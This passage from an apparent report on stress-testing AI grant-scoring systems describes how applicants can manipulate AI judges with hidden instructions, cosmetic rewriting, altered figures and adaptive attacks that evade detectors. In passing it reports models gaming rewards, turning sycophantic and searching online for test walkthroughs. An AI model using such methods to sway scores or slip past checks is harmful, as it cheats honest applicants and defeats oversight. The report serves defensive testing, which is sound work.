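The vulnerability to hidden instructions probably carries over, because it comes from the way language models receive text and has little to do with the document's purpose. The size of the effect may differ. Teo and colleagues' own system ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may resist better or worse, so a funder would have to measure the effect on its own system.

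Superficial editing may matter more for grants than the modest figures suggest, because the models tested on UKRI's applications gave them such similar scores. But Hatzel and colleagues measured the effect of one particular model editing text that it then scored itself, and most applicants will not know which model will score their work.

The findings on fabrication apply least to grant scoring. An invented result in a paper has to agree with the paper's tables and methods, but a grant application describes proposed work, so an applicant can invent a partner's commitment or a promising pilot result in one sentence without contradicting anything else in the document. Neither experiment tested this kind of fabrication. They also left out budgets and the track records of named applicants, which paper reviewers rarely need to consider. A grant test should start by manipulating those sections,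 because the experiments on paper review don't show how easily they can be gamed.

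## Testing with attacks the developers have not seen

If a funder repairs every weakness found by the tests described so far, its system will resist the manipulations the testers thought of, but applicants may think of others. The repairs may also have taught the system to recognise particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness, and rerunning the old attacks can't show whether that happened. To find out, testers need a reserve set of attack families that they keep from the system's developers until the final test.

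Work on image recognition showed the problem early. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models to classify photographs despite deliberate distortions, then tested them on kinds of distortion not used in their training, such as simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 meant that a model did as well as models trained against that distortion. Models with ordinary training scored 7 against the standard distortion, which slightly alters every pixel, and 14 on average against six unforeseen ones. Moderate training against the standard distortion raised these scores to 72 and 42, so some of the benefit carried over. Stronger training raised the first score to 88 but lowered the second to 32, so a test using only the standard distortion would have favored the more strongly trained model even though it did worse against the unforeseen ones.

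### Three grades of novelty

The smallest change to a known attack is new wording within the same family. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AI judges, language models that grade other text. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and many passed "answers" with no content. The team retrained two judges on 20,000 empty answers labelled as wrong, keeping the ten phrases used in the test out of the training data. The false-pass rate fell to nearly zero. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a less clear-cut result for planted instructions that take effect only under some condition. A detector caught 88 per cent of attacks assembled from components absent from its training, with false alarms on 4.7 per cent of harmless documents.

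A new family of attacks exploits a weakness that the developers had not considered. For example, a filter for invisible text may stop every hidden instruction but miss an inflated claim of impact, which is visible because the applicant wants people to read it.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence in place and designs the next attempt around it, using an old family of attacks or a new one. CAISI, the US centre whose evaluation records Hamin and Edelman searched, gives an example in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which concerns AI assistants that read emails and files. Its staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for one model, using some tasks to design the attacks and others to test them. The success rate was 81 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the best existing attack. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of manipulation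 in paper review, describes a defence that identified many fixed hidden instructions but became less effective when the attacker could adapt to it.

A sealed reserve set can't cover adaptive attackers, who design their attacks after seeing the defence. A funder therefore needs a separate exercise in which testers study the finished system and attack it within a stated budget. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) states such a limit for its own results, which describe attacks that use a fixed amount of computing, not what an unconstrained attacker could do.

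### How AI judges fare against held-out attacks

We found no test of a grant-scoring system against types of attack its developers had not seen. The nearest evidence comes from AI models that judge answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer. They trained three judges to resist strings discovered on one developer's models, then tested the judges on strings discovered on other developers' models.

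The results differed sharply between judges. For one built on a Qwen model, the false-pass rate on held-out strings fell from 98 per cent to 0.4 per cent. For Omni-Judge, built on a Llama model, the rate on known strings fell from 99 per cent to zero, but the rate on held-out strings rose from 30 to 32 per cent. A developer who checked only the known strings would have reported complete success in both cases. In one of the four question sets, 99 per cent of Omni-Judge's held-out failures came from a single kind of string absent from its training. When the team retrained it with equal attention to nine kinds of string, the held-out rate fell to 10 per cent.

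Li and colleagues also reran their search on the corrected judges, as an adaptive attacker might. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge, but the same kind of search had found very little on it before the correction, so this is limited evidence that the correction worked. Strings found on other models were a greater threat to Omni-Judge, and about 12 per cent of a fresh batch of those still fooled it after the correction. These tests replaced the whole answer with the attack, which no grant applicant could do, so the percentages won't carry over to applications.

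The team also tried their strings on one of the judges that Zhao, Liu and colleagues had retrained. At least one string fooled it on 9.6 per cent of the problems in one mathematics set, although none of the original ten phrases did. Some of that rise comes from trying many more strings on each problem. Even so, the original study found a near-zero rate only for phrases much like the ones in training.

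Paper review is a closer parallel to grant scoring. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes hidden instructions and a model that reviews papers against each other over several rounds. They then tested the reviewer against attackers built on models not used in its training. Against the strongest of these, the reviewer accepted 45.3 per cent of the papers that deserved rejection, compared with 56.4 per cent for an untrained reviewer and 46.6 per cent for one trained in a single round. With no attack, the figure was 29.5 per cent. The extra rounds did improve how well the reviewer ranked papers under attack. But every attacker used hidden instructions, so the test covered new wording within one family of attack.

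*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy for automated judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. These judges had agreed closely with people on fixed test sets, but when they were compared with 6,642 human labels on replies produced by several attacks and models, they did little better than chance on average. People labeled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, so the judges would presumably do better on an ordinary mix of replies.

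### Building a reserve set

Testers should divide attacks by family, so that all the examples of a family are either known to the developers or held in reserve. If testers reserved a random third of the examples instead, the developers would already have near-copies of most of the reserved ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect in detectors of malicious prompts. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time from training, their detector classified 71.1 per cent of harmful requests correctly. When they held out both datasets of harmful requests, it classified 44.6 per cent correctly, apparently because the two were so alike that training on one had prepared the detector for the other. For two other categories of attack the difference was a percentage point or less, so dividing by example is sometimes harmless, but testers cannot know in advance when it will be.

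Reports should also give separate results for known and unseen attacks. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test for paper review with equal numbers of clean papers, papers with known attack patterns and papers with unseen patterns. Their best detector caught 92.9 per cent of attacks, but that figure combines the known and unseen patterns. If the detector caught all the known ones, it caught only 85.7 per cent of the unseen ones.

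The boundaries between families of attack are partly a matter of judgement. Before sealing the set, the funder can ask two people to sort the attacks independently, using one-line definitions, and see whether they agree. Li and colleagues ran a similar check with a rule-based program and two language models, which sorted strings into the nine kinds almost identically.

The funder should commission the attack families from people who use different methods, and keep them apart while they work. A security researcher, a professional grant writer and a former panel member would probably look for different weaknesses, whereas three security researchers who had read the same papers might all submit the same family. The overlap between contributors can also be used to estimate how many families exist. If two teams each devise ten families and five match, a formula that ecologists use to estimate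 animal populations gives a total of 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20. If only two match, it gives 50. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will think of the obvious families first.

A third party, such as another funder or a university group with no stake in the result, should hold the finished set of attacks and run the test on an isolated copy of the system. If the funder's own project team held the attacks, it would be under pressure to give the developers hints as the launch date approached.

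The holder and the funder also need to fix the pass criterion in advance. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, set each detector's cutoff before the evaluation and kept it the same for every test set. For a grant-scoring system, the criterion would state which applications to use, how many runs to make, how large a score gain counts as a successful attack and how many attack families may succeed. It should also limit the harm to honest applicants. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, an off-the-shelf detector would have ranked first if only successful attacks had counted. It cut the share of bad papers accepted under attack to 10.6 per cent, but did so by rejecting 88.1 per cent of the good ones.

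Running the test costs little compared with inventing the attacks. With the earlier design of 22 applications and ten runs per version, testing ten families of attacks against the same unaltered originals would take 2,420 reviews, or about $1,200 at the earlier price of 50 cents each. If all ten families are ineffective, there is still about a 22 per cent chance that at least one will seem to raise scores, so the criterion should require a second test, on fresh runs, for any family that seems to do so.

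### What no successes in ten families would show

Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts with hidden instructions and none raises the score. If such attempts succeed at a rate r, the probability of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r that brings this probability down to 5 per cent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 500 attempts, that is 0.6 per cent. This is good evidence about hidden instructions of the kind the tester used, but no evidence about invented partners or inflated impact, which the tester did not try.

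Even within one family, 500 similar attempts may provide less evidence than 500 independent ones. CAISI tried attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent over all 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would have been close to 100 per cent. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, even with repeated attempts.

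To draw a conclusion about unseen families, the tester has to count families. The same formula gives an upper bound on the share of families that would succeed if the tester drew the reserve families independently and at random.

| Reserve families tested, none successful | 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If attacks from all ten families fail, the result is still compatible with a system that one family in four would defeat. Making 50 or even 5,000 attempts with each family would not lower this upper bound. If the test has only an 80 per cent chance of detecting a family that works, the bound for ten families rises to about 32 per cent.

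Published tests often use very few attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98 per cent of the held-out attacks on average. This excellent result is a counterexample to the idea that defences never generalise. But all four families had the same aim, and four is a small sample. Even if none of them defeated the detector, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of new families that would defeat it is 53 per cent.

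### Why the bound is optimistic

The calculation assumes a random draw from all the attack families that applicants might use, but no list of those families exists. *PIDS-Bench* states a similar assumption, that its attacker picks from a fixed distribution over six types of injection, receives no feedback and does not adapt. Contributors to a reserve set will submit the families they think of, and the developers have probably thought of the same ones.

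The ten reserve families may also exploit fewer than ten weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models with planted instructions. Some attack families often worked across models and situations, perhaps because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions. If the ten families test only five separate weaknesses, the bound rises from 26 to 45 per cent.

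An even bigger problem is that applicants choose their attacks. If only five in every hundred attack families work, a random set of ten would contain none of them 60 per cent of the time, and the system would pass. Applicants who tried several families and talked to one another would gradually abandon those that fail, until almost every manipulated application used one that works. The bound limits the share of families that succeed, but the number of awards honest applicants lose depends on how many manipulators use a successful family.

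Most people who try to manipulate automated scoring are less resourceful than this. The job applicants caught hiding text in their résumés mostly relied on keywords, an old trick that may no longer work. Testing with known families of attack is therefore useful for judging how a system will perform in its first round or two. But grant applicants learn from decisions, and universities employ staff to notice what succeeds.

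The contest suggests that a determined crowd will eventually find an attack that works. Its participants made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Gray Swan, the company that ran it, reports success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across the models, with successes continuing at a roughly constant rate over three weeks. A tester who made 500 independent attempts against the most resistant model, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, would still have had about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none succeed.

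### How a reserve set wears out

Some reserve attacks will leak. A contributor may publish a paper about one or take a job with the developer. A scoring system with web access could also find a description of its own test online. Hamin and Edelman found that AI models searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs during security tests, and that these searches led to the successful solution in at least 0.3 per cent of the records for one set of tasks.

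Repeated use makes a set of attacks a less reliable test, even if nobody leaks them. The same problem affects holdout data in statistics, which an analyst sets aside to check conclusions drawn from the rest of the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that the check is reliable if the analyst uses it once. If she looks at the result, adjusts her model and checks again, the model begins to fit chance patterns in the holdout data. Their remedy is an algorithm that checks findings for the analyst while revealing as little as possible about the holdout. If a finding from the main data holds up, the algorithm only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns a figure with random noise added. With n independent data points in the holdout, the analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the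 number of findings that fail the check grows no faster than n².

Ten attack families are far too few for that guarantee to be useful. A second argument from Dwork and colleagues works better here. A developer can respond only to the answers she receives, so if those answers could have taken M forms, she could have built at most M next versions. The chance that her next version wrongly passes is at most M times the chance for a version fixed in advance.

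If 26 per cent of attack families would defeat a fixed system, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing a random set of ten. If the holder tells the developer which of the ten families succeeded, the report can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, forms, and each could lead to a different next version. Multiplying 5 per cent by 1,024 gives a limit far above 100 per cent, so one detailed report removes the guarantee. If the holder says only "fail", there is just one possible next version, and the chance that either the first or the second version passes wrongly is at most 10 per cent. For three versions the limit is 15 per cent, but using 14 families instead of ten would keep it below 5 per cent. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar restriction for scientific data, releasing only yes-or-no answers.

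A bare "fail" gives the developer nothing to repair, however, and it would be perverse to conceal a serious weakness from the people who could fix it. A workable rule accepts that each disclosure uses up a family:

- The holder reports only a pass or a fail while a set is in use, and the funder limits the number of submissions beforehand.
- The holder retires a family when the developers learn its content, when its author joins them, or when something similar appears in public.
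- After a failure, the developers receive the successful family, which joins the known attacks. A new contributor supplies a replacement.
- Any new claim about unseen families requires a new set.

Funders will be tempted to skip the last requirement because it is expensive. But if one of ten attack families succeeds, the upper bound is 39 per cent, and repairing the system against that family does not lower the bound to 26 per cent. Rerunning the nine families that failed the first time mainly shows whether the repair broke something.

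### Secrecy and outside checks

A reserve set of attacks is informative only while it is secret, so people outside the test cannot check its quality. A funder could commission ten rewordings of one trick, call them ten families and announce that its system had passed. Rejected applicants and journalists would have no way of finding out. Funders award public money and ask applicants to justify every cost, so saying that the test is secret is a poor answer to a complaint.

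Publishing the attacks would let anyone check their quality, but developers could then train on them and applicants could copy them. Kang and colleagues published their attacks and asked developers not to train on them. That request may work with researchers who want to know whether their methods generalise, but it is much less likely to work with a supplier that has a contract at stake, and it wouldn't restrain applicants.

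As a compromise, a funder can publish the method, the number of attack families and the results, but withhold the attacks themselves. The method would cover how the funder recruited contributors, how it decided that two attacks belonged to different families, and what counted as a pass. Some researchers already do something similar. Zhao, Khan and colleagues describe their attacks and results but do not release ready-made examples or scripts, and Li and colleagues plan to give their strings only to people who register.

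The holder can make such a report easier to trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of the sealed file before the test. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents. An independent auditor can inspect the attacks in confidence and confirm that the code matches. Once the developers have closed a weakness, the holder can also publish a description of the retired family of attacks, so that outsiders can see whether the test was demanding, although a year or two late.

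If a funder announced, while the system was still scoring live applications, that one of ten families of attack had succeeded, applicants would learn that a working trick existed and was worth looking for. It would be safer to suspend the automated score, repair the weakness, and then publish the failure with dates. Until then, applicants in the affected round would have to take the funder's word, and an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could reassure them only as far as they trusted the auditor.

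## Finding out whether a correction generalises

When developers learn that a manipulation works, they usually make a correction, which is a change to the software or the procedure around it meant to stop that manipulation. The funder needs to find out whether the correction also stops other manipulations, and how much it harms applicants who never tried to manipulate the system. How a correction works gives some idea of which manipulations it could stop. Testers should write down their predictions before the test, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

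### Controlling what the model reads

The simplest correction removes text that people can't see. A funder can turn each page into an image and give the model only the images, so that it receives roughly what a human reviewer would. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised AI reviewers' scores by planting white text in conference papers, and they note that a system working from images would not receive that text. The funder also has to discard the file's text layer. Teo and colleagues' system received the text along with the images and missed most of the planted instructions.

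This correction should stop hidden keywords and hidden instructions in any wording, but it can't affect anything visible. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which a language model rewrites a whole paper cosmetically to raise its AI review scores. This costs about 25 cents a paper, and the correction can't stop it because all the rewritten text is visible.

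Images also give applicants something new to manipulate. Zhao and colleagues, whose detectors for paper review were described earlier, altered figures in ways that people would not notice. This raised scores from small open-weight models by 9 to 14 points out of 80. Resizing and compressing the figures, as a submission portal might, removed only about a quarter of the gain. Few applicants could do this, because the team needed full access to a model's internals to design the alterations. But the altered figures also raised scores from larger models that the team had not used to design them.

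Another correction is meant to separate the funder's instructions from the applicant's text. The simplest version is a warning to ignore any instructions in the document. Before Zhao and colleagues added such a warning, planted instructions worked on 72 to 95 per cent of papers. Afterwards, they still worked on 68 to 95 per cent, and the scores of papers without planted instructions fell.

A stricter version uses a model that can return only a number or a choice from a list. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested one such model, Jev, in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. They cite earlier work in which explicit instructions steered only 1.8 per cent of its decisions. When they instead added comments that gave no orders and no new facts but argued for a wrong reading of the case, they flipped 34.7 per cent of the decisions Jev had got right, and between 47 and 67 per cent on five other models. The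 attacker could query the model up to 100 times per case and see its probabilities, which few applicants could do, so the rates would probably be lower for grant applications. Still, separating instructions from text seems likely to generalise to new wordings of an order but unlikely to generalise to persuasion.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the model decide again without the outsiders' comments and hold back any change that depends on them. This blocked every attack they replayed, which was guaranteed because the comments could no longer affect the result. A funder can't copy this directly, because the applicant writes nearly the whole application and little would be left to score without that text. The remedy might work for optional material. For example, if letters of support change a score, someone could phone the people who signed them before the change counts.

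That call is a simple case of checking claims against outside evidence, which is the natural correction for invented partners and pilot results. Such checks should work however the applicant words the lie, but they do little about inflated forecasts of impact. If the funder uses software to check claims by searching the web, an applicant can publish a page that confirms the claim or contains instructions to the model. Honest applicants whose partners have no website may also look suspicious.

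### Limiting how far one trick spreads

If the model scores each section in a separate run, a boast about impact can't raise the score for methods. With four equally weighted sections, a trick that adds 0.8 points to one section adds 0.2 to the overall score. This should help against any manipulation confined to one section. Section-level scoring was also the most consistent set-up in the EPSRC study. But an applicant who repeats the trick in every section still gains the full 0.8, and a model that receives the budget and the impact claims in separate runs can't detect a conflict between them.

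The runs need to be separate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI system that judged many review comments on the same paper in one conversation, and its early judgements influenced the later ones. On one paper, it kept rating points about reproducibility and methods as significant when experts thought them marginal or unimportant. A gamed opening section could raise the scores of later sections in the same way.

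Combining several models might help because it dilutes a trick that works on only one of them. Zhou and colleagues used a program to refine hidden instructions against one model at a time, then tried those instructions on others, with scores out of ten. Instructions refined on DeepSeek's model raised its scores by 2.94 points, Gemini's by 1.79 and GPT-5's by only 0.15. A funder who averaged the three models' scores would have cut the gain to 1.63. Instructions refined on Gemini carried over better, and the three-model average would still have risen by 2.26.

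Models may also share preferences that people don't have. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Averaging scores can't remove a preference that every model has. Similarly, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers combined several reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, and found that this slowed gaming without preventing it.

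### Comparing the old system with the new one

To test a correction, someone has to keep a working copy of the old system. Both systems then score the same applications during the same weeks, so that a supplier's update or an easier set of applications can't pass for an improvement. Each application appears in several versions:

- the original, and a copy with a placebo edit
- copies manipulated with each seen family, meaning those the developers knew about when they made the correction
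- copies manipulated with each reserve family
- a copy with a real defect, to check that the score still falls when merit does

With 22 applications, four seen families, ten reserve families and ten runs per version, the two systems together produce 7,480 reviews. At the earlier price of 50 cents each, they would cost about $3,700.

All the scores should come from fresh runs. Otherwise, lucky scores in the first test could make the gains from seen families appear to shrink even without a correction.

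The tester should also divide each system's gains by the standard deviation of that system's scores. A correction that compresses all the scores into half the range will halve every gain in points, but a manipulated application will still overtake as many others in the ranking.

The adaptive round comes last, because the testers need to study the finished correction. It is necessary because a correction that catches known attacks can miss new ones designed to evade it. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek's model look for planted instructions before scoring each paper. Known attacks had raised the average score from 7.06 to 10. The model detected 99 of 100 of them, and the average fell to 7.27. When they generated new instructions designed to avoid detection, the model caught only 24 of 100 and the average rose to 8.11. This round should also test both the corrected and uncorrected systems, because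 measuring how much protection the correction still gives requires knowing how well the new instructions work without it.

Adaptive testers should be free to combine families of attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test of a commercial judge from Alibaba with its own defences. Conventional attacks failed, but a combination of two methods raised the average mark it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6.

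### The generalisation ratio

Let G_old and G_new be the mean score gains from a set of manipulations on the old and new systems. The fall in gain is G_old − G_new, and

generalisation ratio = fall on unseen families ÷ fall on seen families.

A ratio of 1 means the correction reduced the gain from unseen families as much as it reduced the gain from seen ones. A ratio of 0 means it left the gain from unseen families unchanged, and a negative ratio means it increased that gain.

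Suppose that every family gains 0.8 points on the old system. On the new system, seen families gain 0.1 and unseen families gain 0.6. The ratio is

(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.

The correction protects the funder mainly against applicants who don't know about it and so keep using known tricks. If scores are normally distributed with the reviewers' standard deviation of 0.82 from the first EPSRC call, and one in five applicants wins an award, a lone manipulator's chance of winning was 55 per cent before the correction. It falls to 24 per cent with a known trick, but only to 46 per cent with an unseen one.

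The ratio becomes meaningless when the correction barely affects the seen families. If their gain falls from 0.80 to 0.75 while the unseen gain falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio is 2, even though the correction hardly works. Noise alone could produce differences that small. With 22 applications, ten runs per version and the noise levels assumed in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error is about 0.11 points for each gain and about 0.15 for each fall in gain. Even the ratio of 0.29, if it came from a single unseen family, could then lie between about −0.1 and 0.7.

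Unequal starting gains cause a different problem, and they are common because testers find the most effective tricks first. If the gain from seen families falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the gain from unseen families falls from 0.2 to zero, the ratio is again 0.29, although the correction has stopped the unseen families completely. Dividing each fall by its starting gain solves this. The correction removed 100 per cent of the unseen gain and 87.5 per cent of the seen gain, which gives a proportional ratio of 1.14.

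Averages can also hide a family on which the correction fails. If the gains in four of five unseen families fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and the gain in the fifth stays at 0.8, the ratio is a fairly high 0.8, and applicants will use the fifth family. A high ratio doesn't show that a correction is strong either, since one that cuts every gain from 0.8 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1. The tester should therefore publish the four gains used to calculate the ratio and the largest gain that remains in any unseen family.

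### What transferred when researchers retrained AI judges

Retraining on manipulated examples labelled with the correct verdicts could in principle generalise further than any filter, because the model might learn to ignore a whole class of irrelevant features, though it might also just memorise the examples. The evidence again comes from models that judge text other than grant applications.

Li and colleagues' tests of retrained judges, described earlier, provide enough figures to calculate the ratio if we replace score gain with the percentage of wrong answers the judges passed.

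| Judge and retraining | Known strings | Held-out strings | Ratio | Proportional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary sample | 99.4 → 3.7 | 98.3 → 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Omni-Judge, ordinary sample | 99.1 → 0.0 | 30.4 → 32.3 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Omni-Judge, nine kinds equally | 99.1 → 0.2 | 30.4 → 10.0 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR, ordinary sample | 4.8 → 1.7 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

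Li and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen3-30B and Omni-Judge to the training examples. A single kind of string made up 44 per cent of Omni-Judge's examples, compared with less than 30 per cent for the Qwen judges. The last row has the small-denominator problem, because Qwen2.5-RLVR gave few false passes even before retraining. Retraining removed about two-thirds of them on both sets, despite the low ratio of 0.32. The held-out fall from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent is only 12 answers out of 1,200.

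The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When the team retrained Omni-Judge on the ten strings that had fooled models most often, it still passed 98 per cent of wrong answers with held-out strings. Retraining instead on ten strings chosen for variety cut this to 4 per cent. Retraining on fifty strings, mostly of two kinds, produced a judge that resisted known strings almost perfectly but failed on held-out ones 99.9 per cent of the time. The team trained each version only once, so luck may explain part of these differences, but the results still suggest that retraining on the most damaging attacks may not protect a system against others.

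Even filtering affected two judges very differently. When Li and colleagues removed every string that contained special symbols or formatting, Omni-Judge's held-out rate fell from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent without retraining. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent, because it was also vulnerable to ordinary words. A funder can't assume that a filter that worked on one model will work on its replacement.

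The team trained a small model on mathematics by trial and error, with Qwen3-30B grading its answers. Over 20 training runs, the small model received 11,594 passes for empty answers. With the retrained judge, it received 74. This drop was surprising and encouraging because the team describe the empty answer as a trick the model found for itself, outside the set of strings they had discovered.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested transfer more systematically, on search engines' ranking models and on reward models. They trained these models in several ways, including against character changes, word changes and inserted sentences, then tested each trained model against each kind of attack. Training against one kind often failed to protect against the others. Inserted text in particular exploited weaknesses that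 training on word swaps did not cover. Combining training methods could protect a model better than using a single method, even against the attack that the single method targeted. The researchers also warn that a model can seem more robust than it is if the attacker gets too few attempts.

Protection against gaming can sometimes transfer between quite different domains. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an "auditor" to recognise gaming from a reward model's internal signals, and report that an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress gaming in others. Gaming also transferred. A model trained to game a score for computer code became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for sycophancy.

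Together, these results give a funder some reason to try retraining on varied examples, but they don't justify assuming a ratio near 1 without measuring it.

### Harm to honest applicants

A correction can pass every manipulation test and still be bad. In Li and colleagues' experiments, retraining Omni-Judge on five varied strings cut its held-out failure rate to 1.25 per cent, the lowest rate in the experiments, but the retrained judge rejected about one in six correct answers. The comparable check for grants is to compare how the old and new systems score the damaged copies. If deleting a sampling plan lowered the score by 0.5 points on the old system and lowers it by 0.2 on the new one, the correction has removed more than half of the system's responsiveness to that defect.

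Corrections can also shift everyone's score. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares AI ratings of unmanipulated papers under standard and strict instructions. With the standard instructions, all five models rated papers higher than human reviewers had, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average. With the strict instructions, three models rated papers lower than the human reviewers had, while one still rated them 1.7 points higher. A uniform drop does no harm if the funder ranks applications, but it would fail honest applicants if the funder uses a fixed quality threshold. A drop that is larger for some kinds of applicant does harm in either case.

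Which groups are most at risk of being wrongly penalised depends on the correction. Detectors that look for strange text may penalise technical writing. Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to find nonsense strings planted to raise scores, and it wrongly flagged 8 per cent of clean papers, often because it mistook equations, code or raw data for an attack. A search for hidden text may flag the image descriptions that authors add for people who use screen readers. A correction aimed at smooth, machine-written prose would put second-language writers at risk if they used AI for translation, which some funders explicitly permit.

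Two studies suggest that an uncorrected system may already disadvantage applicants who write for themselves. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that human reviewers scored AI-written and human-written research proposals about equally, at around 3.5, while two AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. The difference was largest for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 94 per cent of proposals that people had developed with AI and to 76 per cent of those that people had developed together. A human panel's average scores for the two groups were almost the same. These comparisons are rough, because the human reviewers in the physics study often disagreed.

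A tester can measure both risks by describing the same project in second-language English, plain fluent English and AI-polished English, then scoring all three versions on both systems. The correction should narrow the gaps between their scores. The test should also include honest applications with heavy mathematics, unusual layouts and accessibility features. For each group, the tester reports the average change in score and the share of applications that cross the funding line in either direction. The funder should set limits for both measures before it sees the results.

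False accusations need a separate calculation, because even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that a funder receives 10,000 applications. All three rates here are assumed:

- 1 per cent of applications contain hidden instructions.
- The detector catches 97 per cent of those.
- It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

The detector then flags 97 manipulators and 198 honest applicants, so two-thirds of the applicants it flags are honest. If manipulators adapt and it catches only 24 per cent of them, as in Zhou and colleagues' adaptive round, it flags 24 manipulators and the same 198 honest applicants, so nearly nine in ten of those flagged are honest.

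Small tests can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is very low. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged none of 30 clean papers about attacks on AI systems, which should have been among the hardest to clear. That is encouraging, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a funder would need to test about 3,000 clean applications without a false alarm. Applications from before language models came into use would be a good source, since nobody then had a reason to write instructions to one.

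A flag should therefore lead to an inspection, and the detector should not affect the score. In Zhou and colleagues' first design, one model both detected manipulation and scored the papers, and 17 of the 100 manipulated papers scored more than 1.5 points below their clean scores. This was in effect an unannounced penalty, and an honest applicant flagged by mistake might receive it too. When the team used a separate step to detect and remove the planted text before scoring, no paper fell that far.

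### Whether a human reader settles the matter

Funders often answer concerns about automated scores by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review is also a correction, and potentially the broadest one, because a person can't follow an instruction hidden in white text on a white page and may know that a claimed partner doesn't exist. How well it works depends on which applications people read and whether they have already seen the machine's score.

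Evidence on the second point is thin. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI, an AI conference, gave its human reviewers AI-written reviews. Most reviewers surveyed said the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper, and a minority said it had. People's accounts of what influenced them are not very reliable, and these accounts concern reviews of papers rather than grant proposals. However, the two reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation reinstated 46 of the 122 proposals that the algorithm had flagged, so they weren't just approving its verdicts.

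Even modest deference to the machine's score would matter. Suppose a manipulation raises that score by one point, and each of three reviewers who see it raises their own score by 0.3 points. The average human score then rises by 0.3 points, nearly as much as if the software had supplied one of the three scores itself. Calling the machine's score "advisory" would therefore give almost no protection against the manipulation.

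A funder can use past applications to measure how much of a manipulation's effect on the machine's score carries over to reviewers' scores. If the manipulation is invisible to people, all the reviewers read the same document. Half of them, chosen at random, see the machine's score for the original, and the rest see its score for the manipulated version. The share that carries over is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the difference between the machine's two scores. A third group who record their own scores before seeing the machine's would show whether scoring in that order prevents the effect.

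To save reviewers' time, some funders may prefer to have people read only the applications near the funding line. That works if the band they read is wider than the gain from manipulation. With a band of 0.3 points on each side, a trick worth 0.8 can lift an application from 0.4 below the line to 0.4 above it, and nobody will read it. Because model scores bunch together, reviewers would have to read many applications to cover a safe band. With the spread of Gemma's scores in the first EPSRC call and one award for every five applicants, a band of 0.3 points on each side would already contain about 55 per cent of all applications.

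Having a person read every application that the software would reject protects honest applicants from the software's mistakes, including those that a bad correction introduces. It would have answered the main complaint about CRANE. But like the "la Caixa" check, it misses manipulated applications that the software passes, so people should also read a random sample of the passed applications, without knowing the scores. If 5 per cent of the passed applications contain manipulation that a careful reader would notice, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these.

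## What a test may pay for

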